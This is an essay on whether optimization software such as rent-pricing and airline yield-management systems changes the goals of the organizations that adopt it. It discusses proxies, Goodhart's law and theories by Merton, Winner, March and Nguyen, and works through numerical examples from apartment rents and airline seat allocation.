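# Do optimization tools reshape the goals of the organizations that adopt them?

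## What it means for a tool to change an organization's goals

A large American landlord aimed to keep 97% or 98% of its apartments occupied until it adopted RealPage's rent-setting software. It then ran its buildings at 95% occupancy and took in 3% to 4% more revenue, according to 2017 remarks by RealPage's chief executive that ProPublica reported.

Airlines, hotels, car rental firms and colleges have bought the same general kind of optimization software, mostly to reach goals they already had. Some of them now seem to have different goals. It is hard to tell whether the software is responsible, and harder to tell whether their goals changed at all. A landlord that uses such software, for example, may always have wanted money and learned that keeping buildings very full is a poor way to make it. Or it may once have valued full buildings slightly for their own sake, and stopped. In both cases,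 an outside observer would see the same result, a few more vacant units in every hundred.

### Objectives, constraints and proxies

An optimizer is software that searches for the decision scoring highest on a stated objective, then recommends it or carries it out. The objective is the quantity its builders set it to maximize, such as revenue per flight or a building's monthly rent. A constraint is a limit that every acceptable decision must meet. In *Convex Optimization*, Boyd and Vandenberghe write the general problem as minimizing a function f₀(x) subject to conditions fᵢ(x) ≤ bᵢ, where x represents the decision-maker's choices. Maximizing revenue fits this form because it is the same as minimizing negative revenue. Their example is an investor choosing how much to put into each of several assets, within a budget, with limits on each holding and a minimum return.

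An optimizer picks the plan that scores highest on its objective, such as revenue, and constraints only rule out plans that break them. If a landlord requires at least 90 apartments to stay full, the optimizer will reject any plan that fills only 89, however much revenue it would bring in, and a 91st tenant counts only for the added rent. Anything left out of both the objective and the constraints has no weight, so the optimizer will choose a plan that earns one more dollar, however much that plan reduces the thing left out.

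A principal is the person or organization on whose behalf a tool, an employee or an AI system acts. For rent-setting software, the principal is the landlord. In a large company, that means owners, executives, regional managers and leasing agents, who may not all want the same thing.

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for a goal. Objectives are very often proxies, and sometimes this is openly acknowledged. In *Revenue Management*, McGill and van Ryzin (1999) survey four decades of research on yield management, the practice of setting prices and availability to get the most revenue from fixed capacity that can't be stored, such as seats on tonight's flight. They state that the aim is profit. But an airline's short-term costs are largely fixed and one more passenger costs little to carry, so in most situations it is enough to maximize revenue. Revenue is therefore a reasonable proxy for profit,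 but only under certain conditions. McGill and van Ryzin list lost goodwill among the costs that complicate the calculation. A passenger who loses a seat on an overbooked flight may choose another airline next year, and tonight's revenue will not include that loss.

### Stated goals, working targets and implied goals

People use "the organization's goal" for several different things, and a new tool can alter one of them while leaving the others alone.

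An organization's stated goals are the ones in its mission statement. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 management article, draws on Charles Perrow's writing about organizations to describe such official goals as "purposely vague and general", with no indication of which goal takes priority when two conflict. UNC's *SOCI110 Module 2*, a set of university teaching notes, describes their main purpose as legitimacy. A landlord whose stated goal is to provide quality homes can keep that goal on its website whatever its occupancy rate.

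Working targets are the numbers that managers measure staff on and pay them for. Kerr's best example is the health claims division of an insurance company, which hoped for accurate payments and tracked accuracy by counting returned checks and letters of complaint. Policyholders complained when the company underpaid them but mostly kept quiet when it overpaid. Managers also tracked the share of claims paid within two days, which discouraged staff from writing to doctors to clear up ambiguous bills. New employees soon learned the office rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!"

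An organization's implied goals are those that would explain its actual choices. An observer who saw only that division's payments might conclude that it valued generosity. McFadden (1976), in *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, made this kind of inference quantitative. From the freeway routes that the California Division of Highways had selected, he inferred the decision rule the agency behaved as if it were following, including the weight it implicitly gave to indirect costs and benefits.

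The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences describes a view on which institutions, like machines and plants, have no states of mind, though their behavior can look like choice. Saying that an organization wants something is therefore shorthand for a pattern in its choices and the reasons its leaders give and accept.

A worse difficulty is that choices depend on beliefs as well as values. A landlord who keeps 97 apartments full when 95 would earn more may care about full buildings, or may not know that 95 is more profitable. The encyclopedia therefore separates models in which preferences change because beliefs change from models in which basic evaluations change. It also reports that some authors reject the second kind and hold that underlying preferences stay fixed even when they appear to change. People can likewise say that a firm always wanted profit. That explanation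 fits nearly any change in behavior and is sometimes true, so it has to be checked against evidence other than the behavior it explains.

### Four readings of the same change

When an organization adopts an optimizer and its choices shift, one of four things may have happened, or several together.

In a correction of means, the organization keeps its goal and learns a better way to achieve it. In a replacement of a proxy, it also keeps its goal but changes the measure that stands in for it, for example from occupancy to revenue growth. The new measure misses different parts of the goal than the old one did.

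In a change of decision-maker, the decision passes to people or software that weigh things differently, though nobody's values change. In a change of ends, the organization comes to want something different for its own sake, or stops caring about something it used to value. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's "value capture" and the political theorist Langdon Winner's "reverse adaptation" both describe how this can happen. Only a change of ends is a change of goals in the full sense, although a tenant facing a higher rent may have no reason to care which of the four kinds of change caused it.

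In a hypothetical building with 100 identical apartments, 97 rent at $1,500 a month, and the owner collects $145,500. At $1,560, only 95 rent, but the owner collects $148,200. Software set to maximize revenue picks the higher rent, which brings in $2,700 more a month and leaves two more apartments empty.

Suppose the owner also values each filled home at v dollars a month beyond its rent. The lower rent is then worth 145,500 + 97v to the owner and the higher rent 148,200 + 95v. The lower rent is better only when 2v is more than 2,700, so v must exceed $1,350, nearly a full month's rent for each occupied apartment. An owner who cares moderately about full buildings, with a v of $400, should still choose the higher rent. So the move from 97 to 95 filled homes shows only that whoever now sets the rent has a v below $1,350, and that person may still care quite a lot about keeping homes filled.

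Software that maximizes revenue counts v as zero, whatever value the owner gives it. The owner can restore v by adding it to the objective or by imposing a constraint. ProPublica reports that RealPage's clients can adjust a setting for how full they want their buildings to be. A floor of 97 occupied homes would bring back the $1,500 rent at a cost of $2,700 a month, or $1,350 for each of the two homes it keeps full. Economists call this kind of figure a shadow price. Lecture notes from Queen Mary University of London give the example of a firm that makes goods from limited raw materials. The shadow price of a material is how much a little more of it would add to the firm's best result. An owner who keeps a floor of 97 out of habit is acting as if v were at least $1,350, perhaps without having considered whether it is.

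What v includes also matters. Part of it may be financial, since an empty apartment has to be advertised, cleaned and watched, and neighbors who see many empty apartments may leave. If so, the problem with setting v to zero is that revenue is an imperfect proxy for profit. But v may also include something that never turns into money, such as a dislike of leaving homes vacant in a town where people need them. In that case, the software has left out one of the owner's goals.

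All four readings fit the same move from 97 tenants at $1,500 to 95 at $1,560:

- Correction of means: the owner's v was always zero, but the owner believed that a rent of $1,560 would leave only 90 tenants and bring in $140,400. The software forecast 95, and the forecast was right. Any number from 94 up would have made the higher rent pay.
- Replacement of a proxy: the owner cared about long-run profit and never did the sum. Occupancy was easy to count, so the owner watched occupancy, and now watches monthly revenue. Revenue exposes rents that are too low, which occupancy hid. It also hides some of the cost of finding new tenants, which occupancy had kept in view.
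- Change of decision-maker: a leasing agent used to set the rent, and a bonus for each signed lease, or fellow feeling for the applicants, gave the agent a v of $1,500. The owner's was $200 throughout. One of RealPage's developers told ProPublica that agents had too much empathy, and that this was one reason for moving pricing off-site.
- Change of ends: the owner's own v was $1,500, and after some years of revenue reports it is nothing. No new fact about tenants or vacancies justifies the drop. The owner has just stopped minding.

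Learning is harder to separate from a change in goals than this implies, because information can alter what people value without giving them a reason to. An owner who reads every month that a scruple cost $2,700 has learned something true, and may decide on reflection that the scruple was never worth that much, or may just get tired of paying for it.

### Goodhart's law

This is easy to confuse with Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). The better-known wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, is Strathern's generalization (*Why machines will still not rule the world*, 2026). *Embedded Agency* lists four mechanisms. Selecting on an imperfect measure selects partly for its errors ("regressional"), so a coach who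 drafts basketball players on height alone gets tall players but misses some skill. Hard optimization can push the measure into a range where the old relationship no longer holds ("extremal"). High occupancy is usually a good sign, for example, but a building that is full every day of the year is probably underpriced. Acting on the measure may do nothing for the goal ("causal"), as when a manager fills apartments by offering free months. Other people may also game the measure ("adversarial"), as when an agent paid by the lease signs tenants who cannot afford the rent.

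*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the harm from optimizing a measure depends on the gap between the measure and the true goal, and in particular on how often that gap is enormous. It distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does damage. The strong form is more likely when the gap has a long tail, so that enormous gaps are not so rare, because the options with the highest scores are then mostly the ones with the largest errors. Many proxies hold up tolerably well, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that stronger optimization does not always reduce performance on the target. It advises validating a proxy under the selection pressure it will face, since a correlation in past data is weak evidence of how the proxy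 will perform under that pressure.

When a measure goes wrong in this way, the organization's goal may not have changed, and its leaders would be dismayed to learn that the number had stopped tracking it. HEPI's *When university metrics backfire* (2026), an article from a British higher-education think tank, describes academics who manage their publication portfolios, fit their topics to what journals seem to expect and work on their teaching indicators, some of them only to survive in a demanding system. A lecturer doing this may care about teaching as much as ever. A goal can also change while every measure still works. An apartment company can measure its occupancy accurately and no longer care whether it is 95% or 98%. A bad measure can itself lead to a change in goals, when people who have pursued it for years no longer mind that it is bad.

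### Telling the readings apart

One test is to remove the tool, and another is to watch what the organization does when the new policy loses money. Suppose demand falls, so that a rent of $1,560 attracts only 92 tenants and brings in $143,520, while $1,500 would still attract 97 and bring in $145,500. An owner who goes back to $1,500 was pursuing income all along. One who keeps $1,560 because the whole company has become proud of its average rent per home has either got stuck on a new proxy or acquired a new end. If the software license lapses and occupancy drifts back to 97% within a season, the new aim existed only in the software, and the case looks like a change of decision-maker. A policy's survival after the tool is gone is weaker evidence than its reversal, because the company may have learned a useful lesson from the tool, or its staff may have forgotten how to price by hand.

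Probably the most telling test is whether an organization still serves things outside the objective when doing so costs little. An owner who cares a good deal about filling homes might still refuse to give up $2,700 for two more tenants. But suppose that raising the rent from $1,500 to $1,516 would reduce the number of tenants from 97 to 96. Revenue would rise by $36, from $145,500 to $145,536, and one more home would be empty. An owner with a v of even $50 would leave the rent alone, while revenue-maximizing software would raise it. If a company used to refuse trades like this and now knowingly accepts them, its v has fallen almost to nothing, and learning that vacancies can increase revenue does not explain the change. But a pricing system can make thousands of small trades that no executive ever sees, and in that case the company has handed over the decision without necessarily changing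 its goals. Showing the executives a few of the trades and seeing whether they object would help determine which has happened.

Company records show changes in pay, targets and authority. If a company starts basing leasing agents' bonuses on revenue instead of signed leases, it has changed its working targets, and if a central office takes over setting rents, it has changed who decides. Neither means that the company's ultimate goals have changed, but both make such a change more likely to last, because the company will go on to hire, train and promote people who have only known the new target.

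The reasons leaders give are also evidence, though they can mislead. If a chief executive once defended full buildings because they kept income safe, and now defends some vacancies because they raise income, the justification is the same, which suggests that the company has corrected its means and kept its goal. If the old defense was that people should live in the homes, and nobody in the company now thinks that point needs an answer, the goal itself appears to have changed. But Kerr lists hypocrisy among the causes of bad reward systems, meaning that the people giving the rewards may be getting the behavior they want while saying they do not want it, so an organization that appears to have lost a value under the influence of software may never have held it.

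A final test is to compare adopters with organizations that did not buy the software. If similar landlords without it also drifted from 97% to 95%, the likelier cause is a tight housing market, new investors or some shift in the trade. If they went from 97% to 96%, the software could explain about half of the adopters' two-point change. This comparison can understate the software's effect, because non-adopters may copy adopters or raise their own rents when the building next door does. It can also overstate the effect, because a company that already cared only about revenue is more likely than most to buy software that maximizes it, so users and non-users may have had different aims before anyone installed the software.

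## Earlier theories of how tools and measures change ends

The idea that a means can turn into an end is much older than pricing software. The sociologist Robert Merton gave one of the best-known accounts in a 1940 essay on bureaucracy, reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). Later writers proposed other mechanisms. Many economists would say that none of these mechanisms is needed to explain what a business does, because it seeks profit throughout and changes only its beliefs about how to get it.

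### Rules that become ends

An office works well only if its officials behave predictably, so it trains them to follow its rules and rewards them with pensions and promotion by seniority. Merton argues that the resulting devotion is often stronger than the work requires, much as engineers design a bridge to bear more than its expected load. Officials become attached to the rules themselves and apply them to cases the rule-makers never foresaw, even where this works against the rules' purpose. Merton calls this the displacement of goals.

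His best example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot of Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen declared his intention to become an American citizen in 1927, and the law required five years of continuous residence. The naturalization bureau ruled that the Antarctic expedition had interrupted his residence, although he had traveled on a ship under the American flag to a base called Little America, in a region that Americans had explored and claimed. The residence rule presumably exists to test an applicant's attachment to the country, and Balchen's part in an American expedition was fairly good evidence of that attachment.

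Merton thought that self-interest explains only part of such behavior and that officials also take pride in their craft. Even pickpockets do, and some take extra risks for the prestige of picking a left front trouser pocket.

If Merton is right, the staff of a firm that adopts an optimizer will come to treat its recommendations as rules and overrides as misconduct. Even if the owners' goals stay the same, staff will keep accepting the recommended price when the market changes in a way the software's builders did not foresee.

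But the old target could itself be a displaced goal. A landlord may have adopted a 97% occupancy target because full buildings made money, and kept it after they stopped being the most profitable. Software that lowers occupancy to 95% would then return the landlord to its original aim of making money. The fall in occupancy alone doesn't show whether the software has displaced the landlord's goal or corrected an earlier displacement.

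Merton also described the opposite change. Mars Hill Audio quotes his remark that technique turns ends into means, so that something people once valued for itself becomes worthwhile only if it helps achieve something else. The worry that landlords have stopped valuing full buildings for their own sake is closer to this than to Balchen's case.

### Ends cut to fit the technique

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), Langdon Winner argued that people adjust their ends to suit the means they have, which he called reverse adaptation. He starts from the ordinary picture of tool use, in which a person has an end in mind, picks a tool, uses it and judges the result against that end. In large technical systems, few people see that whole sequence. Most operate one part or consume the product, and hardly anyone can compare the results with the original purpose.

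Standards that make sense for running a system, such as speed and efficiency, spread to activities they don't suit. Winner mocks speed-reading courses, which treat reading as a way to take in the most information per minute and ignore that people sometimes read slowly in order to think.

His most relevant example is the American college entrance exam. Because a computer scored the tests, they could record only what a student could express by filling in squares during a four-hour sitting. Many students spent much of their last year of high school practicing for them. An official of the testing organization said that teachers expected schools to stop valuing writing if the exam did not require it. This could happen without anyone deciding that writing was unimportant. Still, teachers who dropped essays to protect their students' scores may not have changed their values.

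Winner thinks large organizations go further and shape the sources of their goals. They control their markets, influence their regulators, stimulate demand for what they produce, and publicize threats or shortages that justify expansion. When they finish one mission, they look for new ones. After the moon landings, NASA proposed a space shuttle, planetary exploration and colonies on asteroids, and Winner says the underlying argument was always that the aerospace team should stay together. An apartment company with a pricing department might similarly look for more things to price, such as parking spaces and lease lengths.

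On this account, a firm that adopts an optimizer will come to want what the software can forecast and score, and will rearrange its business to make the software work better. A goal that is hard to measure, such as a building where neighbors know each other, should fade even if nobody argues against it.

Winner denies that technology runs itself, which is how some people understood theories of this kind. He says someone is at the wheel, though the relation between driver and car is not the usual one. He also answers a harder objection, that human needs have always depended on what a society can supply, so technology never had an independent set of ends to corrupt. He accepts that needs depend on their surroundings, but replies that organizations now stimulate and direct people's wants more deliberately than in any earlier period. This makes his claim one of degree, which he does not measure.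 He suggests checking how much of the federal budget or consumer spending fits his model, then says that such tests are not his purpose.

He also allows that the patterns are not universal and that markets influence which technologies appear. Given these concessions, one firm that kept its goals intact would hardly refute him. Refuting him would require a comparison across many firms.

A simpler explanation also fits several of his cases. NASA's managers and contractors wanted to keep their jobs and budgets, and may have wanted this all along. If so, nobody's ends changed, and the people with the most to gain from the system's growth won the argument about what it should do next.

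### Goals found by acting

Merton and Winner both assume that an organization had a proper goal to begin with. The organization theorist James March doubted that organizations usually have one. NYU Stern's *The Technology of Foolishness*, a class handout on his 1971 essay of that name, lists three articles of faith that he found in modern society: that purposes exist before choices, that actions should be consistent with beliefs and social roles, and that calculating consequences is better than relying on intuition or tradition.

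The standard definition of rational choice rests on the belief that goals come first. The economist Herbert Simon called behavior "substantively rational" when it suits given goals within given limits. An optimizer depends on the same assumption because it needs an objective before it can start.

According to *Entrepreneurial logics for a technology of foolishness* (2005), March held that a choice involves two guesses, one about the consequences of an action and one about what the person choosing will want in the future. Software can greatly improve a landlord's guess about how many tenants will pay $1,560, but it does little to help the landlord predict whether running buildings for revenue will still seem like a good approach after three years of doing it.

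March's 1978 essay *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice* opens with a student who asked, after a lecture on decision theory, whether its procedures might make people's actual decisions worse. They could do so by making people settle their goals too early. March's remedy was to treat goals as hypotheses and sometimes to act before having a good reason. He gave the example of parents, who push children into activities they don't yet enjoy, hoping the children will come to value them, but expect adults to know what they want before they act. *March and the pursuit of organizational intelligence* (2020), a survey of his career, concludes that he thought organizations needed both careful procedure and "sensible foolishness", partly because their goals are unstable and inconsistent.

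A change of ends can be a kind of learning. A landlord might leave a few apartments empty because it makes more money, then find that staff can move a family from a flooded home into one the same afternoon. The landlord might come to care about being able to do that, which no earlier ranking of the landlord's goals would have included, and keep some apartments empty even when it costs money.

But people can describe almost any change of goals as a discovery once it has happened, even a gradual shift toward whatever a monthly report measures. It would help to know whether the landlord tried more than one policy, and whether anything besides the report influenced the decision. A firm that learns in March's way should revise its objective as it goes and sometimes depart from the software's advice to see what happens, because always accepting the recommended price gives it very little new evidence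 about what it wants.

### Value capture

Nguyen (2024) begins *Value Capture* with two friends of a relative who spoiled a European holiday with their Fitbits. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and canceled dinners because they had not met their daily targets. Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship, and that the step count was just clearer than anything else they cared about.

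His definition has three conditions:

1. An agent has values that are rich and subtle, or is still working them out.
2. The agent's surroundings, often an institution, present an explicit version of some value, typically a simpler, standardized or numerical one.
3. That version, unmodified, comes to dominate the agent's reasoning in the area it covers.

Value capture can be voluntary, and many people buy a step counter because they hope it will take over their motivation. But using a number is not enough for value capture. Someone who tracks steps for a few months, asks whether they feel any healthier and drops the tracker if they don't is making what Nguyen calls controlled use of a proxy.

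He distinguishes wholesale capture, in which people come to describe their values differently, from application capture, in which they describe their values as before but use the metric to decide whether they have lived up to them. Application capture seems the more likely danger for a company. A landlord company might sincerely say that it exists to provide good homes, yet judge every building by revenue growth alone.

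Nguyen's own career is an example. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* quotes a podcast interview from around the release of his book *The Score* (2026), in which he recalls entering philosophy for questions about beauty and the meaning of life. In graduate school he learned the rankings of journals and departments and became obsessed with moving up them. He wrote technical papers that bored him, until he asked himself why he was in a badly paid profession that only made sense as a labor of love. This is a change of ends in one person, who later noticed it and objected, so capture need not be permanent.

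#### Why crisp measures win

Nguyen thinks that clear, simple values have a competitive advantage both in private reasoning and when people have to justify themselves to others. One reason is that people can use numbers without knowing the local context. In an example he takes from the historian Theodore Porter, the English once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so its size depended on the soil, the weather and the local game, and only local people could judge it. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can administer a country in acres, but will know less about whether a family could live on the land.

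Large organizations also need policies that very different employees can carry out and that auditors can check. Nguyen can tell himself to exercise until he gets a warm, cheerful feeling, but a company could not make that a policy. People also tend to believe what is easy to process, and numbers are easy to process because they are familiar. A clear score also offers some of the pleasure of a game, since players know what to do and how well they have done it.

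All this favors the person in a meeting who has a number to cite. A manager can argue in one sentence for a rent that will bring in 3% more, but a colleague who thinks it will spoil the building's atmosphere needs listeners who know the building. Nguyen reports that even groups who agree they care more about something vague, such as fostering curiosity, often end up making daily decisions by whatever clear metric is available.

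#### The harm, and whether groups suffer it

Nguyen thinks the main harm is that the captured agent ends up with values that suit them badly. He relies on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who argues that people try specific goals for a while and treat interest or boredom as evidence of whether those goals suit them. Nguyen, a rock climber, was miserable when he tried to climb ever harder routes, and happy after he switched to climbing interesting routes as delicately as he could. A person who takes a metric as given skips this process. Nguyen and March largely agree that goals ought to change with experience, and Nguyen objects to captured goals because they stop doing so.

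He extends the argument to groups. Improvisational comedians have learned by trial and error to accept and build on every suggestion they give each other, a rule that would not work in a philosophy seminar. A group can adjust its values like this only if it has visible signs of how well it is doing. Because a company cannot feel boredom itself, it depends on people who can, and on whether anyone in charge listens to staff who complain or asks departing tenants why they are leaving.

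The evidence of capture is weaker for organizations than for individuals. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found that most American law schools abandoned distinctive missions after *US News* began to rank them, because schools that fell in the rankings lost applicants and donations. Nguyen concedes that the schools may have responded to perverse incentives without changing their values. He finds capture in the applicants, most of whom seemed to care about rank directly.

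His better example of group capture is how governments responded to the United Nations' Human Development Index. Its makers called the ranking a gross oversimplification and attached no reward to it, yet governments became very eager to rise in it. But a high rank presumably brings a government some prestige, which is a kind of reward. Revenue is an even harder case, because the score is itself money, and a firm that pursues it may not be captured at all.

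Nguyen's definition also requires the firm to adopt the measure unmodified. A landlord that changes the software's occupancy setting to suit a particular town has tailored the measure, at least a little. A firm that designs its own objective is closer to what he calls value swamping, in which people help set a shared goal but still narrow it to something they can count. He describes humanities professors at his university who agreed to push for 5% more faculty positions and a 20% increase in the representation of people of color. He wanted to add creative work, but nobody had a way to track it.

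#### Objections and replies

The game designer Jane McGonigal defends the use of points and levels outside games, because they make dull tasks fun. If people choose a tracker to overcome a weak will, it might even increase their control over their lives. Nguyen accepts that value capture is sometimes worth what people lose by it, and says he wants to make that loss clear.

An early version of his paper argued that capture violates autonomy. He dropped that argument after reading feminist philosophers and others who stress how far people's values, even their most autonomous ones, have social origins. He now bases his case on fit and remains undecided about autonomy.

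Another objection is that the examples involve bad metrics, and that better ones would solve the problem. Nguyen replies that institutions need narrow, rigid metrics, and that this makes those metrics poor values for a person or small group to adopt. The reply is less convincing when the agent is a large institution. A landlord with buildings in forty cities needs a measure that works in all of them, and revenue per apartment may suit the landlord well, though it suits the building managers and tenants badly. Nguyen's proposed remedy, "value federalism", would let head office keep its number for decisions that need one while each building pursued its own aims.

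### The case for a constant profit goal

An economist can accept most of these stories about officials and hikers and still deny that they apply to firms. On this view, a landlord who goes from 97 full apartments to 95 is always correcting the means to an unchanged goal.

There are good reasons to hold this view. People tend to get better at pursuing their goals when they have money at stake and can learn from results, as landlords do. Competition also tends to remove firms that ignore profit. But if it drives out landlords who would give up income to fill homes, it changes the aims of the trade as a whole without changing those of any single owner.

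The view becomes unfalsifiable if its defenders infer a firm's beliefs from the behavior they want to explain. If the landlord moves to 95 percent occupancy, they can say it learned better, and if it sees the software's forecast and stays at 97 percent, they can say it believes vacancies have hidden costs.

Separate evidence of the owner's beliefs would prevent this. An old spreadsheet for the hypothetical 100-apartment building might show that the owner already expected a rent of $1,560 to bring 95 tenants and an extra $2,700 a month, but kept the rent at $1,500. If the owner then raises the rent after buying software that makes the same forecast, a new belief about demand can't explain the change, unless the owner had distrusted the spreadsheet.

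A defender might reply that the owner used to believe each vacancy had hidden costs of at least $1,350 a month. With $1,500 in lost rent, a month's vacancy would then have cost at least $2,850, so the owner should gladly have paid for a $500 repair that kept a tenant from leaving and the apartment from standing empty for a month. An owner who refused such repairs probably did not hold that belief.

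The view would also be weakened if a firm kept a policy for years after its own figures showed that the policy lost money, or changed its prices because someone had redesigned a report without adding information. A defender could reply that managers were chasing bonuses while the owners still wanted profit. That may well be right, but then the firm's decisions depend on who makes them, and only the owners have the constant goal. Defenders who state in advance which costs count as losses, and over how many years, have a testable theory that is probably true of many firms.

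No evidence could count against Nguyen's theory of value capture either if researchers treated every firm that watches a number as captured, and every firm that says it has other values as a case of application capture. His condition about control prevents this, provided that researchers check whether the firm ever reviews the number and whether it has changed or dropped one after a review.

The table sets out what each account leads one to expect some years after a firm has installed an optimizer.

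| Account | What the firm does | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal displacement (Merton) | Staff follow recommendations as rules, even in cases the builders did not foresee | Staff readily override recommendations that defeat their purpose |
| Reverse adaptation (Winner) | The firm neglects aims the software can't score and reshapes its business to suit the software | Unscored aims keep their staff and budgets |
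| Goals found by acting (March) | The firm tries different policies and revises its objective in light of them | The objective stays as it was on the day of purchase |
| Value capture (Nguyen) | Leaders judge success by the software's number and stop checking it against anything else | Leaders review the number and sometimes change or drop it |
| Constant profit goal | Prices follow forecasts, and the firm abandons policies that lose money | The firm knowingly keeps a losing policy, or changes policy without new information |

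## How airlines moved from filling seats to maximizing revenue

In October 1972, Ken Littlewood of the British airline BOAC proposed that an airline should maximize the revenue from each flight instead of the number of passengers on it. His paper, *Forecasting and control of passenger bookings* (1972), gave a simple rule for doing this, and McGill and van Ryzin trace the beginning of yield management to that rule.

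If everyone on a flight pays the same fare, carrying the most passengers also brings in the most money, so counting passengers tracks revenue well. In the early 1970s, some airlines began selling cheap and expensive tickets for the same cabin. BOAC offered lower "earlybird" fares to people who booked at least 21 days ahead, hoping to earn something from seats that would otherwise fly empty. But people with cheap tickets booked first and could fill a plane before the full-fare travelers called, so an airline could sell every seat and still earn less than it might have.

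BOAC's new fares had therefore made the old measure unreliable before Littlewood worked out a replacement. Yield management seems to have begun by replacing a proxy that no longer worked.

### Littlewood's rule

Suppose that someone asks for a discount seat some weeks before departure. The airline can take the discount fare, f, now, or it can hold the seat for a later traveler who might pay the full fare, F. If P is the probability that the seat would later sell at full fare, holding it is worth P × F on average. The airline should sell the discount ticket when

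f ≥ P × F.

Each additional seat an airline holds back for full-fare passengers is less likely to sell. The first will almost certainly sell at full fare, and the 150th almost certainly won't. So the airline holds back seats until the probability of selling the next one at full fare falls to the discount fare divided by the full fare, and offers the rest at a discount. It can base this decision on average revenue, and ignore the risk of losing out on any one seat, because it makes the decision millions of times a year.

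Donovan (2005), in *Yield Management in the Airline Industry*, gives an example of a 156-seat Airbus A320 with a discount fare of $250 and a full fare of $399. Protecting a seat for a full-fare passenger is worthwhile only if the chance of selling it at that fare is above 250/399, or 62.7%. Full-fare demand exceeded 80 seats on 62.6% of the 123 days in the airline's records. Protecting an 81st seat would therefore bring in about $249.80 on average, 20 cents less than a certain $250, so the airline protects 80 seats and offers the other 76 at the discount fare.

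An airline that wanted as many passengers as possible would protect none, because a passenger who wants to book today is certain and one who might call next week is not. If enough people want the discount, it fills all 156 seats and collects $39,000. The airline that protects 80 seats does better or worse than this depending on how many full-fare travelers turn up:

| Full-fare travelers | Revenue with 80 seats protected | Empty seats |
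|---|---|---|
| 40 | $34,960 | 40 |
| 51 | $39,349 | 29 |
| 60 | $42,940 | 20 |
| 80 or more | $50,920 | 0 |

With 51 full-fare travelers, the plane leaves with 29 empty seats and still earns more than a full plane of discount passengers. By the example's figures, at least one protected seat goes unsold on up to 37% of flights.

An airline might also value each passenger at v dollars beyond the fare, as the owner of the hypothetical apartment building valued each filled home. It would then compare f + v with P × (F + v), which is Littlewood's rule when v is zero. With v at $100, it would hold a seat back only if the chance of selling it at full fare were above 70%, and with v at $1,000, only if the chance were above 89%. If v were so large that fares hardly mattered, the airline would try to fill every seat.

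Filling seats and maximizing revenue conflict only on busy flights. *Revenue Impacts of Airline Yield Management* (Mak, 1992) simulated a flight with seven fare classes and an expected demand of 200 passengers. On a plane with 150 seats, booking limits raised revenue by 7.7% compared with selling seats first come, first served. The gain fell to 0.05% with 210 seats, and there was none with 230 or more, because the airline could accept everyone.

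### American Airlines

In the United States, intensive work on yield management began with the Super Saver fares that American Airlines launched in April 1977, shortly before Congress deregulated the industry. New low-cost airlines were about to become a serious threat. According to View from the Wing's *Doug Parker Gives An Airline Pricing Masterclass*, American saw that it could run a cheap airline inside its expensive one at almost no extra cost, because it was already flying planes with many empty seats. It only had to stop business passengers from buying the cheap tickets.

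American did this partly with restrictions, known in the trade as fences. A required Saturday-night stay suits a family on holiday but deters a salesman who wants to be home on Friday. American also limited the number of cheap seats on each flight, which required a lot of data. Sabre, the reservation system American had developed in the 1960s, held more than ten years of booking records by the time of deregulation. American's chief executive, Robert Crandall, had staff compare actual bookings in each fare category with predicted ones and adjust the number of cheap seats day by day and departure by departure. Donovan credits Crandall with naming this practice "yield management".

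The work soon became too large to do by hand. American's controllers were responsible for 38 million seats at a time, according to a 1987 trade article that Mak quotes. A large reservation system might have to handle 5,000 requests a second, too many for anyone to weigh each one as it came in. Airlines therefore calculated booking limits in advance, and an agent who took a call saw whether a fare was open or closed.

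By 1988 American had fully installed DINAMO, a system that set the number of seats on sale at each fare. It combined the answers to three problems, which Smith, Leimkuhler and Darrow (1992), in *Yield Management at American Airlines*, call overbooking, discount allocation and traffic management. Overbooking means deciding how many more tickets to sell than there are seats, and discount allocation means deciding how many seats to protect for people who will pay more. Traffic management deals with passengers who change planes. Someone who flies from a small town to New York through a hub uses a seat on two flights and may displace a different traveler on each. The airline should accept the booking only if its fare covers the revenue it can expect to lose on both flights.

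Analysts had previously searched for problem flights themselves, but now the software found the flights and the analysts fixed them. Donovan reports that each analyst got through 30% more work and that "spoilage", meaning seats that flew empty although the airline could have sold them, fell to an estimated 3%.

American estimated that yield management had brought in an extra $1.4 billion over three years, and expected it to bring in more than $500 million a year after that. Mak gives the same $1.4 billion for 1986 to 1990, so the annual benefit may have been smaller. The estimate is also American's own, made when the company was selling the technology. According to INFORMS's *American Airlines*, its operations research group, which builds mathematical models for business decisions, had grown from 13 people in 1982 to about 700 in 1992 and had begun to bring the method to hotels and car rental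 firms.

#### Scoring the controls

Revenue alone is a poor measure of how well an airline controls its seats, since a busy week or a fare war can swamp the effect of any decision. American's group therefore calculated two other figures for each flight. One was the revenue the flight would have earned with no limits on discounts, and the other was the revenue it would have earned with perfect knowledge of who was going to ask for which fare. The difference between them was the revenue opportunity, and the score was the share of it that the airline had captured:

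score = (actual revenue − revenue with no controls) / (revenue with perfect knowledge − revenue with no controls).

If a flight would have earned $40,000 without controls and $50,000 with perfect knowledge, and it earned $47,000, it captured 70% of the $10,000 opportunity and scores 70%. A quieter flight that could have earned between $20,000 and $21,000, and earned $20,900, scores 90% although it took in less than half as much, so the people running it are not blamed for weak demand. In Mak's simulations, a standard method of setting limits captured about 52% of the opportunity on the 150-seat plane and 6% on the 210-seat one.

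The score rates the analysts and the software together, and Mak suggested separate research on the value of the analysts' interventions. The score doesn't include how full the plane was, so a flight with 20 empty seats could score very well and a full one could score zero. American had thus given its seat controllers a working target in which passengers mattered only for the fares they paid.

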